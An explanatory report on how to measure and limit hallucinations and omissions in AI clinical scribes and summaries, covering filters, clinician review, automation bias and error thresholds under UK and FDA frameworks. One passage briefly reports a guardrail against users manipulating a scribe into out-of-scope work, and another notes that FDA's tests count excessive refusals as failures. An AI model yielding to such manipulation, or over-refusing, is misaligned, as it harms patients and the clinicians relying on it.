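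A company might try to show that errors are very rare by multiplying failure rates. If an AI scribe makes major errors in 1% of notes, a filter misses 1 in 10 of those errors, and doctors miss 1 in 10 errors in general, multiplying gives a rate of 1 in 10,000. This is valid only if doctors catch the errors that get past the filter as often as they catch other errors. Butler and Finelli reject a similar shortcut in aircraft software, where engineers have several teams write the same program and assume that the versions will fail independently. Experiments cannot justify that assumption at the reliability levels aircraft need. Independence is also doubtful for clinical notes, since a false statement plausible enough to pass the filter may also be plausible enough to fool the doctor.

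## How many errors filters and clinicians catch

A false statement in a draft can harm a patient only if it is still there when somebody acts on it. Most products put two barriers in its way: a filter, which is software that removes or flags doubtful statements, and a clinician who reviews and signs the result. The residual error rate is the rate of errors left after both:

residual error rate = error rate in drafts × share the filter misses × share clinicians miss

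The last term must be the clinicians' miss rate for errors that got past the filter, not for all errors. The barriers can also add errors, for example when a filter deletes a true statement.

### Filters that check the source

For question answering, the usual safeguards are retrieval and abstention. Retrieval makes abstention safer, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. SmartGuideline's AI Airlock tests showed that combining the two helped but also led to wrongful refusals.

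A scribe already has its source, the transcript, so its filter has to check the draft against it. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a filter for clinical summaries that uses two signals. The first is the share of the model's attention that went to the source document, rather than to the text it had already written, as it wrote each sentence. The second is a language model's judgement of whether the source supports the sentence. The software rewrites weakly supported sentences and checks the summary again. Piya and Beheshti found that this made summaries more faithful than writing them in a single pass. They acknowledge that attention alone does not show that the source supports a sentence, since a model can attend closely to a passage and still misread it.

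A filter that works in the laboratory may not work as well in a clinic. In the AI Airlock, Tortus AI tested two safety mechanisms for its scribe, first in a virtual environment and then on real consultations. MHRA reports that the one that removes hallucinated content stayed effective in both, but gives no catch rate. The other was meant to stop users from manipulating the scribe into work outside its intended purpose. It performed well in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the scribe. MHRA also reports that out-of-scope content fell from about 39% to 20% of real notes with guardrails active, but does not reconcile the two findings. In any case, a company should measure its filter on errors that arise in routine use.

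### Semantic entropy and repeated errors

Some filters need no source. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a method based on how much a model's answers vary. The software asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "5 mg once a day" and "one 5 mg tablet daily" count as the same answer. It then calculates the entropy, a measure of spread:

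H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a system gives ten answers about a dose. If five say 5 mg, three say 10 mg and two say 2.5 mg, the entropy is 1.03. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.33, and if all ten agree, it is 0. The filter flags or withholds answers whose entropy is above a cut-off.

The method works when a model without the relevant knowledge guesses differently each time. Farquhar and colleagues intended it only for these arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. If the model gives the same wrong dose ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model gave the correct dose ten times.

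In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well detection methods catch errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

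The second score follows almost directly from the definition, since a self-consistent error has little or no entropy. Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. A detector trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.92 on varying errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

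Models that reason at length before answering may make this problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else about the model the same. On one set of maths problems, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two of the smaller model's wrong answers to the same problem matched from 38% to 51%. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across five sets of questions. But reasoning also reduced the average share of problems that the models mostly got wrong, from 36.9% to 13.6%. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but a filter that looks for disagreement between answers would probably catch a smaller share of them.

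Althoubi also found that turning reasoning on can reverse what a confidence signal indicates. A higher probability for the smaller model's final answer predicted that the answer was right with reasoning off, but wrong with reasoning on. None of these questions came from clinical work, but the result is a good reason to retest a filter after any change to the model or its settings.

A second model can catch some repeated errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues combined signals from two models and raised the score on self-consistent errors in every test, in one case from 0.73 to 0.83. Two models may be less independent of each other on medical notes. If they were trained on similar notes, both may tend to produce an examination section, and neither can recover an answer that is inaudible on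 the recording. Participants in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* warned that a checking model may share blind spots with the model it checks.

### Choosing the cut-off

Whatever signal a filter uses, someone has to decide how doubtful a sentence must be before the software flags it. If the cut-off flags too few sentences, errors get through, and if it flags too many, clinicians might as well read everything. Conformal risk control is a way to choose the cut-off so that the average loss stays below a chosen limit. *CARE*, a system that Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built for medical summaries, applies it to hallucinations in four steps:

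1. Choose a loss. Here a summary scores 1 if it contains at least one hallucinated sentence that the software did not flag, and 0 otherwise.
2. Collect documents that resemble those the product will handle, and label every sentence in their summaries as supported or not.
3. Have an LLM judge score each sentence from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). CARE averages five readings per sentence.
4. Flag every sentence that scores at or below a cut-off λ, and find the lowest λ that satisfies

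(number of summaries with a missed hallucination + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled documents and α is the chosen limit. With 350 documents and a limit of 15%, at most 51 summaries may contain a missed hallucination. In this invented example, the rule would choose a cut-off of 0.6:

| Cut-off λ | Summaries with a missed hallucination, out of 350 | Left-hand side of the rule |
|---|---|---|
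| 0.2 | 77 | 22.2% |
| 0.4 | 58 | 16.8% |
| 0.6 | 49 | 14.2% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 8.8% |

The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the next summary, which nobody has labelled. The average loss over all n + 1 summaries therefore cannot exceed the left-hand side. If the next summary comes from the same population as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is no higher than that average.

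The argument holds even if the judge is poor, but the limit on trust is then lower, and the software has to flag more sentences to meet the same target. When Bedi and colleagues replaced their judge with a small model that runs on local computers, the software had to flag every sentence.

The guarantee depends on new documents resembling the labelled ones. A hospital that calibrates the filter on adult wards and then uses it in paediatrics has no guarantee there. Bedi and colleagues found that cut-offs were less reliable when applied to another kind of document without recalibration.

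The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. If a tenth of summaries concern children, a filter could miss hallucinations in 60% of the children's summaries and 10% of the adults' and still meet the 15% limit. The loss also doesn't account for severity, so failing to catch a wrong date counts the same as failing to catch a fatal dose.

### How well CARE performed

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote for five tasks, with a limit of 15%. GPT-5 supplied the labels, and the smaller GPT-5-mini was the judge. The last column is calculated from their published rates.

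| Task | Sentences flagged | Labelled hallucinations caught | Summaries with a missed hallucination | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of clinic visits | 14% | 88% | 12% | about 28% |
| Summaries of hospital stays | 14% | 86% | 13% | about 39% |
| Radiology reports | 24% | 83% | 6% | about 22% |
| Discharge summaries from many notes | 23% | 95% | 13% | about 36% |
| Biomedical articles | 8% | 86% | 7% | about 49% |

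The filter met its target on every task and left most sentences unflagged. However, at least half of the flags were false alarms, rising to nearly four in five for radiology reports. Clinicians who keep checking false alarms may stop taking flags seriously. The target is also loose for medical use, since it allows up to 15% of summaries to contain a missed hallucination. Bedi and colleagues present this limit as a moderate example, not a clinical recommendation. A lower limit is possible but produces more flags.

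Flagging kept far more useful text than abstention would have. Under the same limit, a system that withholds doubtful summaries altogether rejected 28% to 84% of summaries, including many without any hallucination.

Omissions were harder to catch. CARE highlights a source sentence if it seems important and seems to be missing from the summary, and each test needs its own cut-off. The team had to calibrate the two cut-offs together, because setting one and then adding the other without calibration missed an average of 19% to 50% of omissions. Calibrating them together caught 89% to 92% of labelled omissions. CARE highlighted less than a third of the source for clinic visits and radiology reports, but 62% to 72% for the three tasks with long documents, so a clinician would have to reread most of those records. It still missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents.

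The labels are a weak point because the judge and the labelling model come from the same family and may make the same mistakes. When Bedi and colleagues added label errors that matched the judge's own, the share of discharge summaries with a missed hallucination rose to 27%. A hospital could avoid these shared mistakes by calibrating on its own clinicians' labels. Measured against labels from two clinicians, the filter flagged 73 of 83 hallucinations. The clinicians disagreed more about omissions. In clinic visit notes, CARE failed to highlight 7% of omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21% according to the other's.

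### What clinicians miss at sign-off

Suppliers often reassure buyers by pointing out that a clinician signs every note, as Fox and colleagues observe. How much protection this gives depends on the miss rate at sign-off:

miss rate = errors left in signed notes / errors in the drafts that clinicians received

Researchers plant errors in drafts to measure the share that gets caught, because ordinary records do not show how many errors the drafts contained. In a study of AI-drafted patient messages that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors missed roughly 70% of the planted errors.

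More evidence concerns wrong advice from software. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

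Wrong AI advice can also make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without help. Some software marks suspicious areas of a scan, and older research found that wrong marks made readers miss cancers they had previously identified unaided, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

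These results may overstate the danger in practice. In the mammogram study, the suggestions were staged and 30% of the later ones were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a real AI system, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Only 12 of those 120 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, although pathologists may have got some of the other 108 wrong for different reasons.

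Reviewers can also correct text very well. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a hallucination reads normally, so it may be harder to spot than a misheard word, which often makes a sentence absurd. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find.

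Doctors who sign their own notes have an advantage over the participants in most of these experiments, because they were present at the consultation. They may remember, for example, that they never examined a rash, even if the note says they did. Their memory helps less at the end of a long clinic, and not at all with a summary of notes that other people wrote.

### Trust and declining scrutiny

In the survey of clinicians reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, respondents verified an average of 70% of the content that AI drafted for them. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. Partial checking is not necessarily careless, since experienced users may concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong. But if errors were spread evenly and readers caught every error in the text they checked, a 70% verification rate would still miss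 30% of errors.

Remaining errors may become harder to catch as products improve. According to MHRA, the TORTUS scribe achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use. If that is the share of statements supported by the consultation, about 1 statement in 90 was unsupported, and a doctor would read roughly three 30-statement notes for each error. Workshop delegates suggested that users may check outputs less closely as a product proves reliable. This was a concern rather than a measured decline, but it is plausible and could cancel out the benefit of more accurate drafts.

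The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Delegates at MHRA's workshop attributed overreliance in hospitals to the software, the setting and the pressure of work rather than to failings of individual clinicians, and they expected manufacturers to design systems that support real review.

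### Whether review aids help

An AI scribe can make checking easier by linking each sentence of a note to the matching passage in the transcript, so that a doctor can check it in seconds without searching the whole conversation. The experiment on effort supports this idea, and *Cognitive reshaping* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. But neither result shows how many more errors doctors catch with source links. Showing users the AI's reasons is less promising. The same review reports that such explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A link to the source is probably safer, because it shows the reader evidence that the AI did not write.

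Bedi and colleagues tested targeted flags in a small randomised study. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. In each review, they highlighted important source content that the summary lacked and then edited the summary.

| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
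| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% counts every omission that CARE put on the screen, whether or not the clinician agreed or did anything about it. Clinicians highlighted only about half of CARE's omission flags themselves. The increase in their own highlights, from 50.4% to 60.3%, could be due to chance (p = 0.08). An automated check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions with and without CARE.

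For hallucinations, clinicians edited flagged and unflagged sentences at similar rates, so there is no sign that the flags guided their corrections. The study was too small to be conclusive, and its clinicians spent over 11 minutes on each document, whereas *For the record* cites a simulation in which editing a scribe's draft took an average of 4.5 minutes. Flags might help more when time is short, but they might also do harm if clinicians start to treat unflagged text as safe.

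### Multiplying the two barriers

Suppose a scribe's drafts contain 200 major hallucinations per 1,000 notes, close to the rate that Asgari and colleagues found. The filter catches 85% of them, near the lower end of CARE's range, and clinicians catch 30% of errors in general, as in the study of patient messages. If the two miss errors independently, the number left in the signed notes is

200 × 0.15 × 0.70 = 21 per 1,000 notes

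The filter does most of the work here. Without it, 140 errors would remain.

The misses are probably correlated, however. Suppose 160 of the hallucinations are plain, such as a drug that nobody mentioned, and 40 are subtle, such as a cause that the patient never gave for a real symptom. The filter misses 5% of the plain errors and 55% of the subtle ones, which is still 15% overall. Clinicians miss 65% of the plain ones and 90% of the subtle ones, which is still 70% overall. The number that gets past both is now

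160 × 0.05 × 0.65 + 40 × 0.55 × 0.90 = 25 per 1,000 notes

This is only slightly more than 21, because clinicians in this example miss most errors anyway. Correlation matters much more when both barriers look strong. The last column of the table assumes that clinicians miss only 10% of errors overall (2.5% of the plain ones and 40% of the subtle ones):

| Errors left per 1,000 notes | Clinicians miss 70% | Clinicians miss 10% |
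|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 21 | 3 |
| Both barriers miss mainly subtle errors | 25 | 9 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 30 | 20 |

With careful clinicians, simple multiplication gives 3 errors per 1,000 notes, but the true figure could be three times as high, or nearly seven times as high in the worst case.

Clinicians who know that software has already checked for hallucinations may also read less carefully and miss more of the errors it does not look for. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study contained about 640 major omissions per 1,000 notes. If clinicians caught 20% of these omissions instead of 30% after the hospital installed a hallucination filter, 64 more major omissions per 1,000 notes would reach the record. In this example, the filter would still remove about 115 hallucinations that clinicians would have missed, but the net reduction in errors would be about 51, less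 than half that number.

Measuring the two barriers together is safer than multiplying separate results. Testers can plant errors in drafts before the filter runs, pass the drafts through the filter to clinicians working at their normal pace, and count the errors left in the signed notes. If 20 of 200 planted errors survive, the combined miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 15%. If drafts average 0.2 major hallucinations each, about 12 to 30 would remain per 1,000 signed notes. Planted errors may not include the subtle kind that both barriers miss, so a company that has found real errors in its main test should send those drafts through the same process, using clinicians who have not seen them.

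## Setting an error threshold for a medical use

A test may show that 12 to 30 major hallucinations remain in every 1,000 signed notes, but not whether a hospital should accept that many. Someone has to choose an error threshold, which is the highest rate of a stated kind of error that they would accept from the product in a particular use. According to MHRA, participants in the UK workshop on hallucinations suggested setting thresholds before approval, for example as a percentage, and monitoring them after release. They did not propose a figure.

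A company or hospital can base its error threshold on the severity of each error, clinicians' performance, or a maximum amount of total harm. It can also list errors it will not accept at all. These methods can give very different thresholds for the same product.

### Separate limits for each level of severity

ISO 14971 leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and DCB0129, the NHS standard for companies that supply health software in England, is similar. Companies commonly use DCB0129 with a matrix that has five levels of severity and five of likelihood, and rates each combination from 1 to 5. Hazards with the lowest rating need no further action, those in the middle need more safeguards, and those with the highest rating are unacceptable.

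The matrix describes likelihood in words, so a company that wants a testable limit has to replace the words with numbers. It also has to convert harms into errors, because a test of draft notes can only count errors. Suppose clinicians miss half of the errors in the drafts, and 2% of the missed errors cause the harm they are capable of causing. One error in 100 then leads to harm, so each limit on errors is 100 times the corresponding limit on harm:

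| Harm the error could cause | Harm accepted | Limit on errors | Notes needed, all free of such errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent disability | 1 in 1,000,000 notes | 0.01% of notes | about 30,000 |
| Serious but temporary harm | 1 in 100,000 notes | 0.1% of notes | 2,995 |
| Extra tests or treatment | 1 in 10,000 notes | 1% of notes | 299 |
| Brief inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 notes | 10% of notes | 29 |

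The last column is the smallest test that could show, with 95% confidence, that a product is within the limit.

Separate limits for serious and trivial errors prevent a product from passing with too many dangerous errors because it makes few trivial ones. They also fit the risk records that manufacturers already keep. But few companies could have clinicians check 30,000 notes, so they would have to rely partly on other evidence, such as a safeguard in the design, to show that a product meets the limit on the most serious errors.

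The result also depends heavily on the conversion. TORTUS's framework assumes that nobody corrects an error. If a company also assumed that every error causes harm, each limit would be 100 times stricter, and even the limit for extra tests or treatment would take about 30,000 error-free notes to verify.

A company can also weaken the limits by dividing hazards into narrow categories. If it lists wrong drugs, wrong doses and wrong frequencies as three hazards, each can stay within a limit of 0.1% while together they affect 0.3% of notes. The limit should therefore apply to the combined rate of all errors of the same severity.

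### Comparison with clinicians

Without the product, patients would get notes written by clinicians, who also make errors. A hospital can therefore require that the AI's error rate exceed the clinicians' rate by no more than a margin set in advance. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The product passes if

upper confidence bound of (AI error rate − clinicians' error rate) < margin

Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point. Reviewers check 2,000 notes of each kind and find major errors in 4.0% of the doctors' notes and 4.2% of the AI's. The difference is 0.2 points, but its 95% upper bound is 1.2 points, so the AI fails. If the AI's rate were 3.8%, the upper bound would be 0.8 points and the AI would pass. If the true rate were 4% for both, reviewers would need to check about 4,750 notes of each kind to give the AI an 80% chance of passing.

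The choice of clinicians to compare the AI against matters as much as the margin. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that sells regulatory services, quotes two comparators that FDA is considering for outputs with no single correct answer. One is a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and the other is "a median clinician in practice". The panel is a much stricter comparator, because its members can correct each other's mistakes. An AI scribe that only matched the median clinician could make the best doctors' notes worse.

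Comparing each new version of a scribe only with the previous one can also lower the standard. If each version is allowed to be 1 percentage point worse, the error rate could rise from 4% to 9% over five versions without a failed test. A hospital can prevent this by comparing every version with the clinicians' original error rate.

An AI scribe that makes errors at the same rate as doctors may cause a different amount of harm. A fault in the scribe can recur in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. The scribe's errors may also be harder to notice. The fairest comparison is therefore between signed notes written with and without the scribe, with errors graded by severity.

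### The debate over 1 error in 100

MHRA reports that some of the experts who advise the AI Airlock thought automated transcription should perhaps have an error rate below 1 in 100. Clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. The report concludes that AI should be compared with current practice in the same field.

The clinicians' admission is a good argument against demanding perfection. It shows that nobody can promise clinicians make fewer than 1 error in 100, but it doesn't show that they make more. A hospital that wants to use current practice as its standard still has to measure the current error rate.

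The report also gives no unit for the 1 in 100, and how strict the standard is depends heavily on the unit. If the limit is 1 in 100 notes, 99% of notes must be free of errors. If it is 1 in 100 statements, and errors are independent, about 26% of 30-statement notes could contain an error. If it is 1 in 100 words, a 300-word note could contain three errors. The TORTUS scribe's precision of 0.989, if it refers to statements, would fall just short of a limit of 1 in 100 statements and far short of 1 in 100 notes.

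Participants proposed a framework that combines the frequency of errors with their severity, instead of a single precision figure. Stakeholders suggested presenting it in tables consistent with the DCB and ISO standards. Suppose one scribe makes errors in 1% of statements, and 1% of those errors are major. Another makes errors in 0.5% of statements, but 20% of them are major. The second scribe makes half as many errors overall but ten times as many major ones.

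Clinicians also warned that they can often judge an error's severity only in retrospect. A severity grade given during a test is therefore partly a prediction, and the company should revise it if an error graded as minor turns out to hurt patients.

### Whether people accept fewer errors from AI

People may accept fewer errors from AI than from their colleagues. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) surveyed staff in the radiology department of a Copenhagen hospital after an AI tool for knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from humans.

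The survey covered one department and a low-risk tool, and it did not ask patients, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. People also do not always act on the numbers they give in a survey. It is still plausible that people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from human readers. A hospital that used these figures as its thresholds would reject a tool that was wrong in 8% of cases and keep human readers who were wrong in 11%, which would expose its patients to more errors.

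A stricter limit for AI makes sense if the AI's errors do more damage, for example because clinicians catch fewer of them. The hospital can measure that difference and include it in the calculation. General distrust of machines is a weaker reason for a stricter limit, although a tool that staff don't trust may bring few benefits.

### A harm budget

A hospital can also start with the number of harms it would tolerate and work backwards. The expected number is

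harms = outputs × error rate × share major × share missed × chance of harm

Here the error rate is the proportion of notes that contain an error. The share major is the proportion of those notes that contain a major error, and the share missed is the proportion of major errors that clinicians fail to correct. The chance of harm is the probability that a missed major error hurts the patient.

Suppose a health service produces one million notes a year. One in ten affected notes has a major error, clinicians miss half of these, and 1% of the missed ones cause harm. The number of harms is then

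1,000,000 × error rate × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 500 × error rate

A limit of 10 harms a year allows major errors in 10/500, or 2%, of notes. If clinicians miss 90% of these errors instead of half, the allowed rate falls to 1.1%.

This method makes every assumption visible, so a critic who thinks that tired doctors miss more than half of errors can change that input and see how the threshold changes. It also shows where improvements would help most. For example, halving the share of errors that clinicians miss would allow twice the error rate for the same number of harms.

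However, most of the inputs are not known well, and their uncertainties multiply. If the share of errors that are major, the share that are missed and the chance of harm could each be anywhere from half to double the values above, the allowed error rate could be anywhere from 0.25% to 16%. The chance of harm is probably the hardest to estimate, because hospitals often cannot tell whether a false sentence in a note contributed to a patient's injury.

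The budget should be a rate, such as 10 harms per million notes, so that it protects patients of large and small clinics equally. With a fixed total of 10 harms a year, a clinic that wrote only 20,000 notes could have an error in every one and still stay within its budget.

Current practice can also help justify the size of the budget. Suppose doctors' own notes contain a major error 4% of the time and nobody checks them after the doctor signs. If each major error has the same 1% chance of causing harm, these notes cause 400 harms per million. A budget of 10 harms per million would then require the scribe to be 40 times safer than the doctors. The hospital might still want that, but it should recognize that rejecting every product that falls short would leave the 400 harms in place.

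### Errors that nobody will accept

Some errors seem too dangerous to have any acceptable rate. A hospital might refuse to tolerate an invented allergy, another patient's results, or a made-up instruction to stop a drug. A list of such errors is easy to explain to patients and staff, and it avoids an argument about whether one invented allergy per 10,000 notes is reasonable.

The weakness of requiring zero errors is that no test can show a rate of zero. If reviewers find no invented allergies in 3,000 notes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 invented allergies per million notes. Requiring zero errors in a test therefore in effect sets a numerical limit above zero, which depends on the size of the test.

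If the rule does not state the size of the test, it also rewards companies for testing less. A scribe that invents an allergy in 1 note out of 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing a test of 300 notes, but only a 37% chance of passing a test of 10,000 notes.

Zero tolerance can still be a useful rule for designing the scribe and responding to its errors. The company can prevent the scribe from adding an allergy unless the transcript names the substance. That rule would not catch every invented allergy. In the consultation that led to the invented aspirin allergy, somebody might well have mentioned aspirin for another reason. A stronger safeguard would require the doctor to confirm each new allergy separately before it enters the record. After release, the company could investigate even a single confirmed case, whether or not the overall error rate remained within its limit.

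These safeguards also need a check for omissions. A scribe can avoid inventing allergies by never recording any, but then the next doctor may prescribe penicillin to a patient who said they were allergic to it.

### How the limit changes with the use

The UK workshop's three groups of uses show why one threshold cannot serve all of medicine. Participants named them "Safe Zones", "Caution Zones" and, for uses where AI should never work without human oversight, "No-Go Areas". They didn't attach error rates to the groups, but the harm budget can illustrate how far apart the limits might be. These invented examples, one from each group, all allow 10 harms per million outputs and assume that one in ten errors is major:

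| Use | Share missed | Chance of harm | Allowed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative letters | 90% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Clinical notes signed by a doctor | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Emergency advice without human oversight | 100% | 20% | 0.05% |

The same tolerance for harm gives allowed error rates that differ by a factor of more than 200. Most of the difference comes from the chance of harm. Human oversight accounts for only a small part, because the allowed rate halves if people miss all errors instead of half of them.

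A company could support an error limit of 0.05% with about 6,000 error-free outputs, so the arithmetic alone does not justify banning unsupervised emergency advice. The case for a ban is that the inputs to the calculation, such as the chance of harm, are poorly known. If the true chance of harm were 40% instead of 20%, patients would suffer twice the expected number of injuries before anyone could correct the estimate.

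### FDA's two axes

FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (released 18 August 2026, docket FDA-2026-N-7874) divides uses more finely, by how independently the device acts and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. FDA presents the paper as a request for comments, not as guidance or a proposed policy.

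Innolitics lists four steps on the first axis. A device may provide information, such as a risk score for heart disease. It may direct action, for example by urging someone to seek emergency care. It may act under a clinician's supervision, or it may act on its own.

The paper's examples show how the axes work together. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust a daily insulin dose ranks high, even though the device only supplies information. Among devices that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

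An output's position on the first axis depends on its substance, whatever its wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. A conversation can also begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions. A limit on errors per answer could miss this change, so testers should also grade whole conversations.

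Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes other factors that FDA is considering. Patients may be less able than professionals to judge whether an output is reliable, and FDA raises a similar question about generalists who use a tool in place of specialists. Tools that advise people where to seek care can fail by not sending someone who needs urgent care or by sending someone who does not need it.

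A single limit on the error rate would be dangerous for such a tool. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 users have an emergency. A system that tells everyone to stay at home is wrong for only 2% of users, but it misses every emergency. A system that catches 190 of the emergencies and also sends 1,960 other people to hospital is wrong for about 20% of users. Most people would prefer the second system, despite its higher error rate. The tool therefore needs one limit for missed emergencies and another for needless referrals.

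The two axes resemble the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, but the match is closer for severity. A device's independence affects how likely someone is to catch an error, but not how often the device makes one. An accurate device and an inaccurate one can therefore fall in the same place on the grid. The grid can show how strict the error limit should be, but a test is needed to show whether the device meets it.

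FDA has not yet turned the grid into requirements. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's paper does not explain how much scrutiny to expect in each region, or how the grid relates to the existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices. Innolitics adds that documentation tools may not count as devices. A hospital that buys an ambient scribe may therefore have to set the error threshold itself.

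### Disagreements over the FDA paper

FDA received more than 500 comments. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the advice varied widely. Many of the disagreements affect how to set a threshold.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because the line between providing information and directing action is unclear. It also worries that sharp boundaries would let a small difference in how a company describes its device lead to very different requirements. Companies might then design products to face lighter requirements without making them safer.

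A calculated limit would avoid such jumps. In the harm budget above, raising the share of missed errors from 50% to 60% lowers the allowed error rate from 2% to 1.7%. But companies could also choose favourable inputs for a calculation, so a regulator would need evidence for each input.

The Chamber also opposes treating devices for patients as riskier by default. It correctly argues that information for a patient to discuss at a later appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a medicine immediately. It sensibly proposes tracing how an output leads to a clinical action and asking who reviews it on the way. Many tools for patients would do badly on that test because nobody with medical training sees the output before the patient acts on it. A reasonable compromise would be to assume that patients miss every error unless the company shows otherwise.

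Groups representing healthcare providers want the makers of these devices, not doctors, to be responsible for safety and performance. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that these groups argue the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. If FDA agreed, it might not let a company rely on doctors to catch the product's mistakes. The share of errors missed in the harm budget would then rise to 100%, and the allowed error rate would fall from 2% to 1%. If FDA did let companies rely on doctors, the companies would have less reason to fix the errors themselves.

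FDA is considering assessing devices in a similar way to clinicians, with tests of knowledge, communication and safe behaviour followed by confirmation in more realistic settings. The Chamber objects that "competency" suggests a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. The Chamber has the better argument for setting thresholds, because a hospital can say how many missed emergencies it would accept, but it is hard to say how many points of general competence a device needs. The two approaches overlap, since several of FDA's proposed tests cover specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. One of the proposed tests also counts excessive refusals as failures.

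FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this because studies before release test only one version on one population, though it also sells the kind of monitoring work such a policy would require. For example, a company might be allowed to show an error rate below 1% before release instead of below 0.2%. This would reduce the smallest possible test from about 1,500 notes to 299, but patients who used the product early would bear the additional risk.

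### The objection that a tolerance licenses harm

Some people will object to any threshold above zero. A budget of 10 harms a year means that managers have planned for 10 patients to be hurt, and each of those patients could fairly ask who agreed to it. Also, if the limit is 2% and a scribe makes errors in 1.2% of its notes, the company may see no reason to improve it.

The usual defence of setting an error threshold is that medicine already tolerates errors without stating how many. Hospitals rely on clinicians' notes, although the clinicians in the AI Airlock acknowledged that nobody can guarantee the notes are accurate. Regulators approve diagnostic tests that miss some cases. Refusing to write down a number does not prevent the harm these errors cause, and it makes that harm harder to compare, reduce or challenge.

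This reply answers the claim that a threshold creates harm, but a threshold can still make a company complacent about errors it could easily prevent. The threshold should therefore be a maximum, with a separate duty to reduce errors further where practical, so that staying below the limit would not excuse a company that ignored an easy fix. British law already points in this direction. The MHRA explains that a device's benefits must outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and that manufacturers should reduce those risks mainly through safe design.

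The reply also leaves out who bears the harm. A scribe could lower the average error rate while making more errors for patients who speak with an unfamiliar accent. Setting limits for particular groups reduces this problem. Involving patients in setting them would also help, because the people who usually do so, managers and engineers, are rarely the ones at risk.

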